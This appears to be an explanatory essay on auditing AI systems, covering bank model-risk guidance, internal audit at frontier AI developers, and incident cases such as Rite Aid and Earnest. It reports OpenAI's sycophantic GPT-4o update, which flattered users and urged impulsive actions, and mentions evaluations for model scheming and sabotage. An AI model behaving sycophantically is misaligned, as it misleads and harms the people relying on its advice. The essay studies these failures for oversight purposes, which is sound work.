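Banks have the longest routine experience of checking models because they have used statistical models for decades to approve loans and estimate losses. From 2011, the main US guidance was a letter known as SR 11-7. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced it on April 17, 2026.

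A central idea in both versions is *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. These experts need the knowledge to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to make others act. A reviewer who lacks any one of these doesn't provide effective challenge.

Suppose the lender applied the banks' approach to the model that scores its loan applications. It would divide the work like this:

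| Role | Main question | Work on the credit-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the model do what I intended? | Chooses the data and method, tests the model and records its limits |
| Validator | Does the model work, and where does it stop working? | Questions the assumptions, compares predicted defaults with actual ones and sets conditions for use |
| Internal auditor | Did the validator and developer do their jobs? | Checks that validation was thorough, happened on time and led to changes |

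Validation has three parts. The validator first examines whether the model's design makes sense, for example whether data from a period of low unemployment can predict defaults in a recession. She then compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the model predicted that 4% of a group of borrowers would default and 7% did, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild it. She also monitors the model as customers and economic conditions change. Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank can't wait, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or watching it more closely until it has been validated.

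Internal auditors generally evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether people follow its policies. An auditor might rerun a few of the validator's calculations to check them, but she wouldn't repeat the whole validation. This makes sense because few people can validate a complex model, and using them twice on one model would leave fewer for the rest. But an auditor who checks only the process can miss a mistake that the validator made while following every step.

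An independent validation can also fail. In January 2012, a review group at JPMorgan Chase approved a new model of how much one of its trading units could lose in a day. The bank's own investigation later found that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result and made the trades look safer. The unit lost more than $6 billion that year. The bank had a validation procedure, but the reviewers were under pressure to finish quickly and missed the error.

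SR 26-2 gives banks more freedom than its predecessor, SR 11-7, which called for a review of every model at least once a year and listed specific tasks for internal auditors. Under the new guidance, which mainly concerns banks with over $30 billion in assets, the amount of checking depends on a model's risk. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators say that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism" on its own. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

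The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also consider the rigor of a validation more important than the validators' place in the organization. That is true of any single review, but a bank must predict which reviewers will stay rigorous when a profitable product depends on their answer, and whom they report to is one of the few things it can control in advance.

### What US regulators did about generative AI

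In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions, from SR 26-2 because both are new and changing quickly. If the lender were a large bank, the guidance would apply to its credit-scoring model but not to its assistant. The footnote leaves each bank to decide, through its own risk management, what controls such systems need. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, predicted that examiners would still ask banks how they test generative AI and who challenges it.

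By mid-2026, federal examiners were raising AI in every routine bank examination, according to a Reuters report cited by Tolomia (2026). They were mainly gathering facts and did not require particular practices. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has since published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

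On November 4, the OCC published the most direct response so far, a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what US law calls artificial intelligence. The framework mainly addresses the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. One of its sixteen components is internal audit and independent challenge.

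Examiners may judge a system's risk by what would happen if it failed rather than by how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

Like SR 26-2, the framework creates no enforceable standards. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the framework doesn't establish supervisory expectations for banks either. Banks may adapt how often they check a system, and how independent the checkers are, to factors such as the possible consequences and how fast the system changes, according to the summary. Banks therefore have a better idea of what examiners may ask about generative AI, but still have no minimum standard for auditing it.

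### Audits at frontier AI developers

The companies that build the most capable models face larger risks than a lender, including help with biological weapons, and most are much younger than the big banks. Gomez and colleagues studied how such a company could set up internal audit. They distinguish three levels at which auditors can work:

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast the result goes out of date | What it can miss |
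|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether filters and refusals work | Quickly, as people find new ways around the safeguards | Theft of the model |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and response to incidents | More slowly | How often attacks on the model succeed |
| Governance | Who decides on a release, who can stop it and what the board learns | Slowest | Controls that fail in practice |

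Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had a risk register and policies for handling incidents, but it left a known software flaw unrepaired, and attackers used it. An auditor who read only the policies would have found little wrong.

Companies staffing an internal audit have to balance skill, security and independence. Employees know the systems and can work with sensitive material without taking it outside the company. An outside firm may look more independent, but it knows less about the technology and has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company consulting or software. Gomez and colleagues consider it most flexible to have an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed. A company can also change its arrangements as it grows. The British bank Monzo went from fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 to a largely in-house function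 by 2024.

Keeping the audits current is also hard. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. By one count that Gomez and colleagues cite, major AI models came out about every 110 days, so an annual audit's findings could be three releases old before the next audit. A quick review of a single urgent problem takes six to eight weeks but provides only limited assurance. Software can check some controls continuously, such as whether logs are complete, but someone then has to audit the software. More frequent audits also take more time from the safety staff whom the auditors interview. A sensible schedule would cover governance yearly and review the model whenever its abilities or safeguards change substantially.

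Unlimited access is riskier at these companies than at a lender, because a stolen model could do great damage. Auditors can work in a secure room or receive access for a limited time. OpenAI, for example, gave the research group Apollo temporary, restricted access to two models' private reasoning so that it could look for signs of scheming. When METR, another independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions instead of inspecting the most sensitive evidence. This protects secrets but makes the result depend more on the company's honesty. Gomez and colleagues recommend that auditors who can't see the technical evidence explain how the gap affects their conclusions.

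Their study compares options without testing them, so it can't show that a company with internal audit would be safer. It was partly meant to help companies carry out commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code must decide who provides assurance about systemic risk and make sure the results reach the board or an equivalent body. The code doesn't specify whether employees or outsiders do the work, and an internal audit function is one way to comply but isn't required.

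Most developers had publicly promised little internal auditing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%, because its policy falls under company procedures that include independent internal audit. It's unclear whether those auditors would examine AI risks or only compliance with procedure. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 25%, and Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10%.

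The companies scored higher on outside audits. G42 scored 90% for promising one every year. Anthropic scored 75% for reviews about once a year, which check whether it follows its procedures but not whether those procedures work.

A company that scores 0% may still have internal auditors who examine AI, since published commitments can differ from practice in either direction, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that weak governance scores may reflect a failure to adopt existing practices more than a lack of known ones. That seems right for internal audit. It is an old and well-understood method, unlike estimating the chance that a model will escape human control, and most of these companies could begin it with existing staff.

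### How prepared internal auditors are

Many ordinary companies would also have to train or hire people to audit AI. In August 2023, the research firm Gartner surveyed 102 chief audit executives. Three AI risks, including unreliable outputs, were among the six areas where respondents were most likely to increase audit coverage. For each of these three risks, at most 11% of the respondents who rated it very important were very confident that they could provide assurance about it.

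That survey is more than three years old, and both coverage and confidence have probably risen since. Plans to cover AI are also weak evidence of how many audit functions examine deployed systems. An auditor could truthfully report having audited AI after an afternoon reading the company's AI policy or after a month re-reading answers and testing controls. Researchers could learn more by asking auditors how many AI systems they had tested in the past year and whether they had looked at any outputs themselves.

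The shortage of technical skill may matter less for a lender than for an AI developer. An auditor needs to know the loan terms to re-read 300 answers about payment plans, and she needs the register and the staff schedule to check whether staff acted on 6 failures. She needs a specialist for questions such as whether the AI judge's error rates still hold after a change of model, but the lender could hire one for a few weeks a year.

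### Who chooses, pays and re-checks the auditor

Skill does not help if auditors have reasons to keep quiet. The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

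The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and kept the old system for one. In the other group, they randomly assigned auditors to plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come simply from assigning more honest people. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution.

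The experiment simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone re-checked their work, so it can't show how much each change contributed. It also involved outside auditors who needed factories to hire them again. Internal auditors are employees with one client, and no firm can assign them at random. Engineers can re-measure smoke against a legal limit, but two careful readers may disagree about whether an AI system's answer misled a customer. The factories' results also went to a regulator that could punish them, while an internal auditor's report goes to a board that may not act on it.

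The finding about honest reporting therefore probably carries over better than the finding about pollution. If the lender's head of product could choose the auditor, set her salary and fire her, the lender would have recreated much of the old Gujarat system inside one company. It can avoid this by giving those powers to the board. The board is a better employer for an auditor, but it isn't neutral, since its members may also prefer not to hear that a profitable assistant should be switched off.

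*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes similar protections for outside auditors of AI developers. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the developer and wait before moving between auditing and working for a developer. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine, the change tested in Gujarat.

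Internal auditors can sometimes find what outsiders miss. In 2002, internal auditors at the telephone company WorldCom uncovered its accounting fraud after the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. The chief financial officer asked the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, to postpone the work. She took it to the board's audit committee instead, and the company soon disclosed $3.8 billion in false accounting. American Banker lists WorldCom's internal audit among safeguards that existed on paper but were not designed to challenge anyone, which is odd given what the auditors found. One case can't show how often internal auditors would do the same, but it shows why they need to be able to reach the board without going through the executives they are examining.

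Re-checking is the part of the Gujarat system that companies most often lack. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reports that some risk managers worry US bank supervisors are starting to substitute internal auditors' work for their own. If so, supervisors would be doing less to re-check the auditors. Professional standards require an outside review of an internal audit function only once every five years, but an assistant's prompt may change every month. The lender's board could instead pay an outside reviewer each year to repeat a random tenth of the auditors' tests, chosen only after the auditors had finished.

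## From a failed output to a repaired system

In the first half of October, the lender's reviewers find 6 wrong answers in their sample of 300. This exceeds the risk register's limit of 4, so on the same day human staff take over questions from customers who cannot pay. The head of customer support, who owns the risk, opens a finding with a deadline. An engineer traces the errors to the assistant's outdated copy of the payment-plan page.

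The engineer can replace the copy in minutes, but the fault will return the next time the lender changes its terms. To prevent that, he sets the copy to update whenever the page changes and adds an alert that goes off if the two versions differ. The head of customer support adds both safeguards to the register, along with the name of the person who maintains them.

The lender also has to help the customers it misled. Staff use the logs to find the 900 answers that drew on the old page. Suppose they read them all and find that 500, sent to 450 customers, wrongly denied a plan. They tell all 450 customers that they can apply, refund any late fees that a plan would have prevented, and correct the missed payments reported to credit bureaus. Customers who have since defaulted are harder to compensate, because nobody knows whether they would have kept up the lower payments. The lender could treat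 them as if their plans had begun on the day they asked. This would help some people who would have defaulted anyway, but it seems fairer than making each customer prove what she would have done.

### The retest

Before the assistant answers these questions again, the lender wants evidence that the assistant's failure rate with customers who cannot pay is below 0.5%. By the rule of three, this requires 3 / 0.005 = 600 error-free answers to such customers.

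Staff are now handling these questions, so the assistant has no live answers to sample. It can still draft answers as questions arrive, without sending them, and reviewers can judge the drafts. Reviewing 600 drafts at a minute each takes ten hours. The engineer should also replay the 500 questions that got wrong answers to check whether this fault is gone. The random sample of drafts can reveal other faults, including any that the repair introduced.

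A clean sample of 600 is still compatible with nearly 100 wrong answers a month. Even a repair that cut the true failure rate to 0.1% would fail this test 45% of the time, because the sample would contain at least one error. The lender could instead read 950 drafts and allow one error, which supports the same 0.5% limit. The same repair would pass that test 75% of the time.

The lender has to choose between these tests before it starts. Suppose it plans to approve the system if 600 drafts contain no errors, but finds one error, reads 350 more drafts, and approves the system if those contain none. Following this procedure raises its chance of approving a system that fails 0.5% of the time from 5% to about 7.5%.

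### What happens when a step is missing

| Missing step | Likely result at the lender |
|---|---|
| Separate sample | The errors are lost among a million other answers until a customer complains |
| Named owner | Customer support and the engineers each assume that the other refreshes the copy |
| Trace | The team rewrites a prompt that was never at fault |
| Lasting repair | The fault returns with the next change of terms |
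| Link between answers and customers | New customers get correct answers, but 450 people never learn that they can apply |
| Retest | Nobody knows whether the repair worked or caused a new fault |

Firms are probably most tempted to skip compensation and the retest, because by then the visible problem has gone away. Media reports offer loose evidence about compensation. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to classify the responses to AI incidents in 6,893 entries from three databases. Each entry was based on one news article. Depending on the database, 30–43% of the entries mentioned an investigation, 20–25% mentioned restricting or correcting the system, and only 13–16% mentioned compensation, another financial measure or a limit on sales.

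Journalists are more likely to report payouts than engineering work, so compensation may be even rarer than these figures suggest. However, some firms may pay without publicity. The entries also include promises, and Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether anyone kept them or whether the responses worked.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

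Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although its published rules for model behavior discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' impressions and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

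OpenAI responded quickly once the model was out. It completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday staff could see that the model was not behaving as it should. They changed its instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The failure came before the launch. OpenAI knew about the risk but had no test for it, and it went ahead despite its testers' doubts. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a launch even when metrics are good. It did not describe any attempt to contact people who might have acted on the model's bad advice.

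This is OpenAI's own account, but the company had little reason to invent details that reflect badly on it. Hindsight may make the testers' warning look clearer than it was. Testers may also feel that something is off before many harmless launches, and OpenAI did not publish how often that happens. A firm can find out how much weight such doubts deserve by recording them before every launch and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

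### Complaints that took weeks to trace

Anthropic had trouble tracing two sets of complaints about its Claude models. One set began in August 2025, when users reported worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company began investigating late that month and found three bugs in the software that runs the models.

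In *Anthropic*, a blog post about the episode, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation for the difficulty. Its tests had not captured the problem, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. A firm with similar controls could make it easy for users to attach the conversation when they complain.

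In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the very different symptoms they described to three unrelated changes, each of which affected different users at different times. Anthropic had resolved all three by April 20, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

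Anthropic also reset every subscriber's usage limits, so the affected users got something without Anthropic having to identify them. That is a sensible remedy for a small harm shared by many people. It would not suit the lender, because a small refund to every borrower would do little for the few who defaulted.

### Rite Aid's false matches

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. When a camera matched a customer's face to a photo on the company's watchlist, employees received an alert on their phones. Most watchlist entries included an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave. The FTC (2023) alleged in its complaint that Rite Aid had neither tested the system's accuracy before using it nor asked either of its suppliers for test results. The company ran a pilot but allegedly did not measure how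 often the matches were wrong. An internal presentation in favor of expansion listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

Rite Aid later switched to software that let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match". Company policy required them to record the outcome of every alert, but according to the complaint, they recorded none for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. In May 2020, employees at a store in the Bronx added a photo that set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them from stores in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and all of those outcomes were bad matches. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid kept the photo active anyway.

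If these allegations are accurate, a rule that suspended any photo after a few bad matches would have caught the fault without Rite Aid needing a statistical sample. Leaving such photos active could cause serious harm. According to the complaint, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and described the program as a pilot in a limited number of stores, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. The FTC said the program ran in hundreds of stores. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided who was right. The complaint draws on the company's own data but presents only the regulator's side.

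Under the settlement the FTC announced, Rite Aid agreed to delete images and models and not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It must also stop using any automated biometric security system whose risks it cannot control. When it acts against customers because of an automated biometric security system, it must notify them. It must also investigate complaints and answer them in writing, and its chief executive must certify every year that the company is complying.

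### Earnest's lending models

In 2025, the student-loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office about its lending models and other practices (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for *disparate impact*, which means worse results for one group than for another, whether intended or not. Until September 2017, one model scored applicants partly by the average default rate at their college. The office alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points.

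The full agreement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes two more alleged failures that would have made errors harder for Earnest to find and fix. Employees who rejected an application had to choose the reasons from a menu that lacked some of the real ones, so they sometimes gave the applicant a wrong reason. An applicant who doesn't know why she was rejected can hardly point out a mistake. Earnest's policy also required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met its fair-lending rules, but the officer allegedly never received any. An internal auditor could have discovered this in minutes by asking for the latest certificate.

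Earnest denies the allegations, and the agreement is not an admission. Under the agreement, the company must test its lending models every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. For each application, it must keep the data, the model's prediction and a record of how it used that prediction. It must also set up an oversight team with a chairperson who is responsible for the tests.

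The agreement gives Earnest 180 days to review its own compliance, another 90 to correct any faults and another 60 to report to the attorney general. Earnest must then report annually for three years. But the agreement sets no numerical limit on differences between groups, so Earnest still has to decide which test results require action.

### What makes managers act on a finding

Managers can easily ignore an audit finding if ignoring it has no consequences. The strongest consequence is a delayed launch. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that when a contribution to an AI system fails an audit, the company pause the release of everything that depends on it, including versions for internal use. A senior executive becomes responsible for the repair and gets a deadline. Less serious faults lead to a conditional pass, and the manager in charge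 gets a deadline to fix them. In both cases, the repair is finished only when the auditors have verified it.

The lender's internal auditors should not have the power to stop a launch, since that is a management decision. The lender can give this power to the head of compliance, or set a rule in the register for when a launch must stop, as it did with the limit of 4 wrong answers. An executive who wants to launch anyway should have to accept the risk in a signed and dated statement that includes their reasons. The auditors can then report to the board how often this happens.

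Missed repair deadlines also need consequences. The finding could go to the chief executive if a serious repair is a week late, and to the board's audit committee if it is a month late. Making this escalation automatic matters more than the exact periods, because otherwise a junior employee has to decide whether to report her boss.

Employees who notice a fault also need protection. Earnest agreed to let anyone at the company report concerns about algorithmic bias to the oversight team "without repercussions", and to create a process for responding. A written promise may not reassure an engineer whose manager decides her bonus. Earnest could let staff report directly to internal audit, and have the auditors check a year later whether those who reported concerns received worse appraisals than their colleagues.

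Publicity can put outside pressure on firms and may lead them to repair faults faster. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a retest done a year after Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of facial-analysis systems. The companies named in the audit had substantially reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, but a company not named in it had not. With so few companies, the difference may have other causes. Internal findings rarely become public, so their repair depends more on the firm's own deadlines and powers.

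Competition may weaken those powers. Frimpong (2026) argues in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* that ethics reviewers at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft lose authority when the pressure to release products grows, even if their committees and policies remain in place. The argument is plausible, but it rests on public documents, which seldom show how often reviewers tried to stop a launch and failed.

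### Turning legal requirements into engineering work

Engineers usually work from a queue of *tickets*, each describing one task, so a legal duty that never becomes a ticket may never get done. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes an attempt to turn legal duties into tickets at an AI startup where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. The researchers extracted 14 requirements from the EU's AI Act and held a 90-minute workshop with seven engineers and developers and a product owner. In small groups, the participants compared each requirement with their current work and suggested ways to meet it. The whole group then ranked the suggestions by impact and effort. The researchers then turned the results into tickets and agreed a 12-month plan with the chief technology officer.

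The participants were keenest on requirements that would also help them or their users. The law required logging, and they already wanted better tools to investigate errors. After they installed a logging system, one engineer said, "Now we can trace exactly what happened." For other duties, such as telling users that they were dealing with AI, they had to do little more than record what the product already did.

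They saw much less value in technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance, which fell in the part of the chart labeled "Money Pit" for high effort and low impact. This is a problem for the lender, because its repair depended on the risk register as much as on the logs. The lender might persuade its engineers by showing them how the register's limit of 4 stopped the wrong answers in October, which would probably work better than telling them that an auditor needs the document.

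The study was small, and the products it covered did not fall into the law's high-risk categories. Jarvers also had a professional stake in the result, although an outside researcher helped run the workshop. The researchers followed the work for only eight weeks, so they could not tell whether the enthusiasm lasted. Even after the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for time and resources.

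### The case against heavy review

Critics argue that a demanding process delays useful systems and leads teams to avoid it. Delay is a real problem even at the lender. If staff spend six minutes on each of the 20,000 questions they take over in a month, the work takes 2,000 hours, or about 13 full-time employees. If the lender doesn't have those employees, customers will wait days for answers that the assistant gets right 98% of the time.

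There is also some evidence that staff avoid "responsible AI" procedures. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed meetings and interviewed staff at a technology organization that was introducing them. Its data scientists largely ignored the risk-assessment templates. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation in a design document, and one team filled in the templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) similarly reports from interviews that product managers preferred precautions that did not slow development or need approval from senior managers.

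These studies support simplifying the process, but not removing it. The templates that Nahar and colleagues saw people ignore were not always compulsory, and one developer said she would use them only if the organization required it. So a firm may get more from a few compulsory checks on its riskiest systems than from long optional forms for all of them. Reviewers should also have deadlines, and if they miss one, the decision should pass to their superior, because automatic approval would reward them for doing nothing.

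Heavy review can also delay repairs. If the lender required three weeks of approvals to replace an outdated page and the assistant kept answering in the meantime, at 400 wrong answers a month it would give about 280 more. OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o update suggests that it is better to make a quick change to limit the harm, then a fuller repair. The lender could let the engineer replace the page immediately and have a colleague check the change the next day, but still require the full retest before the assistant resumes answering those questions.

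## Whether these practices reduce harm: the evidence

At the invented lender, a sample, a register and a log led to a repair and refunds. It is much less certain that real firms working this way harm fewer people. No published study appears to have examined how output testing, risk records and data tracing together affect the people an AI system is used on.

Most research addresses easier questions than whether these practices reduce harm, such as whether firms adopt tests, whether the tests find faults, and whether the findings affect launches. These are separate questions, because a firm can adopt a test that finds nothing, find a fault and launch anyway, or delay a launch without making the system safer.

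| Question | What would settle it | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Do firms adopt the practices? | Outsiders inspect records at randomly chosen firms | Interviews with staff and surveys of executives |
| Do the practices find problems? | Someone plants known faults and counts how many a firm catches | Tests of single techniques, and firms' own reports |
| Do the findings change decisions? | A comparison of similar launches with and without a review | Small experiments with documents, and firms' own reports |
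| Do fewer people come to harm? | A randomized trial that measures harm | A re-test of face classifiers, and studies from other fields |

The evidence is strongest for the first question and weakest for the last.

### What became routine

The August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues gives the broadest account of what firms do, covering 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, staff often tested for bias only because a colleague pushed for it or a scandal had broken, and many kept no records of this work. Studies since 2023 more often describe fixed procedures, specialist jobs and internal audits. Some firms now keep databases of failures reported by users, and some judge employees partly on the quality of their documentation.

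Training and support have lagged behind. More than 120 of the studies found that even staff responsible for this work often lacked the necessary expertise, and more than 120 mentioned that companies gave it lower priority than other AI development. Firms still tend to involve users only after settling the main features. A few studies looked at finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Companies there often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone who knew how to do it.

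The trend is probably real, although most of the evidence compares early interviews with later interviews of different people at different firms. One study did interview the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they reported a broad shift toward taking AI ethics seriously.

Most of the studies relied on interviews, while 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops and only two ran controlled experiments. The review left out studies whose participants all came from outside industry, so it doesn't count every relevant experiment. Interviews are a good way to learn what staff do and why, but they can't show whether a test catches faults or customers are better off. People who agree to be interviewed about responsible AI probably also care about it more than their colleagues do. Only nine of the studies had participants from Asia.

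### Surveys of adoption

Executives' answers depend heavily on what a survey counts as adoption. In September 2026, the accounting firm EY (2026) announced a survey of senior AI executives and concluded that companies' controls were not keeping pace with their use of AI. Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, reports in a short commentary that the 202 respondents worked at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, and that 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy.

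The figures are much lower for more demanding measures. A survey by AuditBoard, which sells audit software, found that 25% of organizations had fully implemented an AI governance program, according to Accounting Today's *For AI governance execution lags far behind ambition*. In a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, only one in five respondents had tested a plan for responding to AI failures, according to Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*. EY and the research firm Oxford Economics published a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders in December 2026. Just 6% said they could monitor most or all of their AI agents, detect problems and recover from them, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

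A policy also does little if people bypass it. In EY's September survey, 47% of respondents said their company had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026), published in the trade publication Compliance Week, reports the same figure. The figure does not distinguish a company that once skipped a review of a minor tool from one that skips every review. In an earlier poll of technology leaders, EY (2026) reported that 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight.

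Public disclosures are an even poorer guide to practice, because a company can publish a policy that its staff never see. Companies can also fail to follow their internal rules. Earnest's compliance officer, for example, allegedly never received the certificates that the company's rules required.

The firms behind these surveys sell help with the weaknesses they report. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) presents the September survey for EY, and McLain is a deputy leader of EY's AI assurance work in the Americas. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at how a question defines "mature" or "fully implemented", though it doesn't make the figures false. AuditBoard sells software, so its report is more credible where it concludes that most organizations are struggling to decide who is accountable rather than to find software.

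### Whether the practices find problems

Individual techniques can clearly find faults. A separate sample of answers to struggling customers will usually catch an error that a general sample misses, and simulated conversations gave OpenAI some warning of how a new model would misbehave. It is harder to tell whether firms that adopt these techniques use them well enough to benefit.

According to Neely, 92% of the organizations in EY's September survey that put AI deployments through formal assurance reviews found problems. This is the most direct figure available for whole companies, but it is weak evidence. A missing date on a form and a model that misleads thousands of borrowers could both count as a problem. Companies may also send their most troubled projects for review. The survey can't show how many problems the reviews missed, which matters more than whether they found any.

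The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed include cases where staff adopted tools and then misused them. Data scientists trusted charts of a model's reasoning without fully understanding them, and used them to explain away suspicious behavior. Other practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. Some tried to prevent bias against women by deleting sex from the data. If the lender did this, its credit-scoring model could still give women lower scores for career breaks or part-time work, and the lender would find this harder to notice because it would no longer have the data to compare men with women.

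Executives may not know which checks they need either. In a survey published in October 2025, EY asked nearly 1,000 senior executives to identify the right controls for five AI risks. On average, 12% answered correctly, and chief risk officers did no better, at 11%. A test like this is better evidence than asking executives how confident they feel, but EY decided which answers were correct, and the people who choose controls day to day may know more than senior executives.

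A firm could directly measure how well its checks detect faults. The lender, for example, could ask an outsider to plant 20 known faults in a test copy of the assistant, such as an outdated policy page or a broken filter, and count how many the lender's usual checks catch. If they caught 15, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such faults caught would run from about 51% to 91%. The board would learn more from even this rough estimate than from a report that reviewers "found problems".

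### The study of 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) looks for signs of good practice in 480 publicly reported AI failures from 2020 to 2026. The sample comes from 1,365 records in the public AI Incident Database and excludes scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases. Software searched the reports and data on each incident for signs that the firm had met requirements of the EU's AI Act, EU data-protection law and a voluntary risk framework from NIST.

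Firms' own monitoring uncovered only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%). Of these, 21 (87.5%) counted as fully or partly compliant with the AI Act's duty to monitor high-risk systems after release. Only 5.3% of the other 456, which journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders exposed, did. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring "appears to be a major compliance catalyst".

This conclusion is close to circular. To code whether a firm had complied with the monitoring duty, the software checked how the incident had come to light and searched for words about monitoring, so an incident detected by the firm's monitoring was very likely to count as compliant. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap (p < 0.001), but the coding method could have produced it even if the firms did not differ in any other way. Monitoring is also one of the five parts of the NIST framework that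 the study coded, so the same problem affects a second comparison, in which 95.8% of the internally detected incidents and 58.1% of the rest were at least moderately in line with that framework.

The group of 24 is also small. Of these incidents, 21 were compliant, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 68% to 97%. The 24 are probably unusual too, because a firm that catches a fault early can often repair it before anyone outside finds out. Suppose that firms caught 9,600 faults themselves and only one in 400 became public, while outsiders found 500 faults and the press reported 456 of them. The database would then contain 24 incidents from internal monitoring and 456 from outsiders, as it does now, even though firms had caught 95% of the faults.

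Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge the small group and the missing incidents, and warn that the gap may not be causal. They do not discuss the overlap in the coding. No one has compared the software's assessments with those of legal experts.

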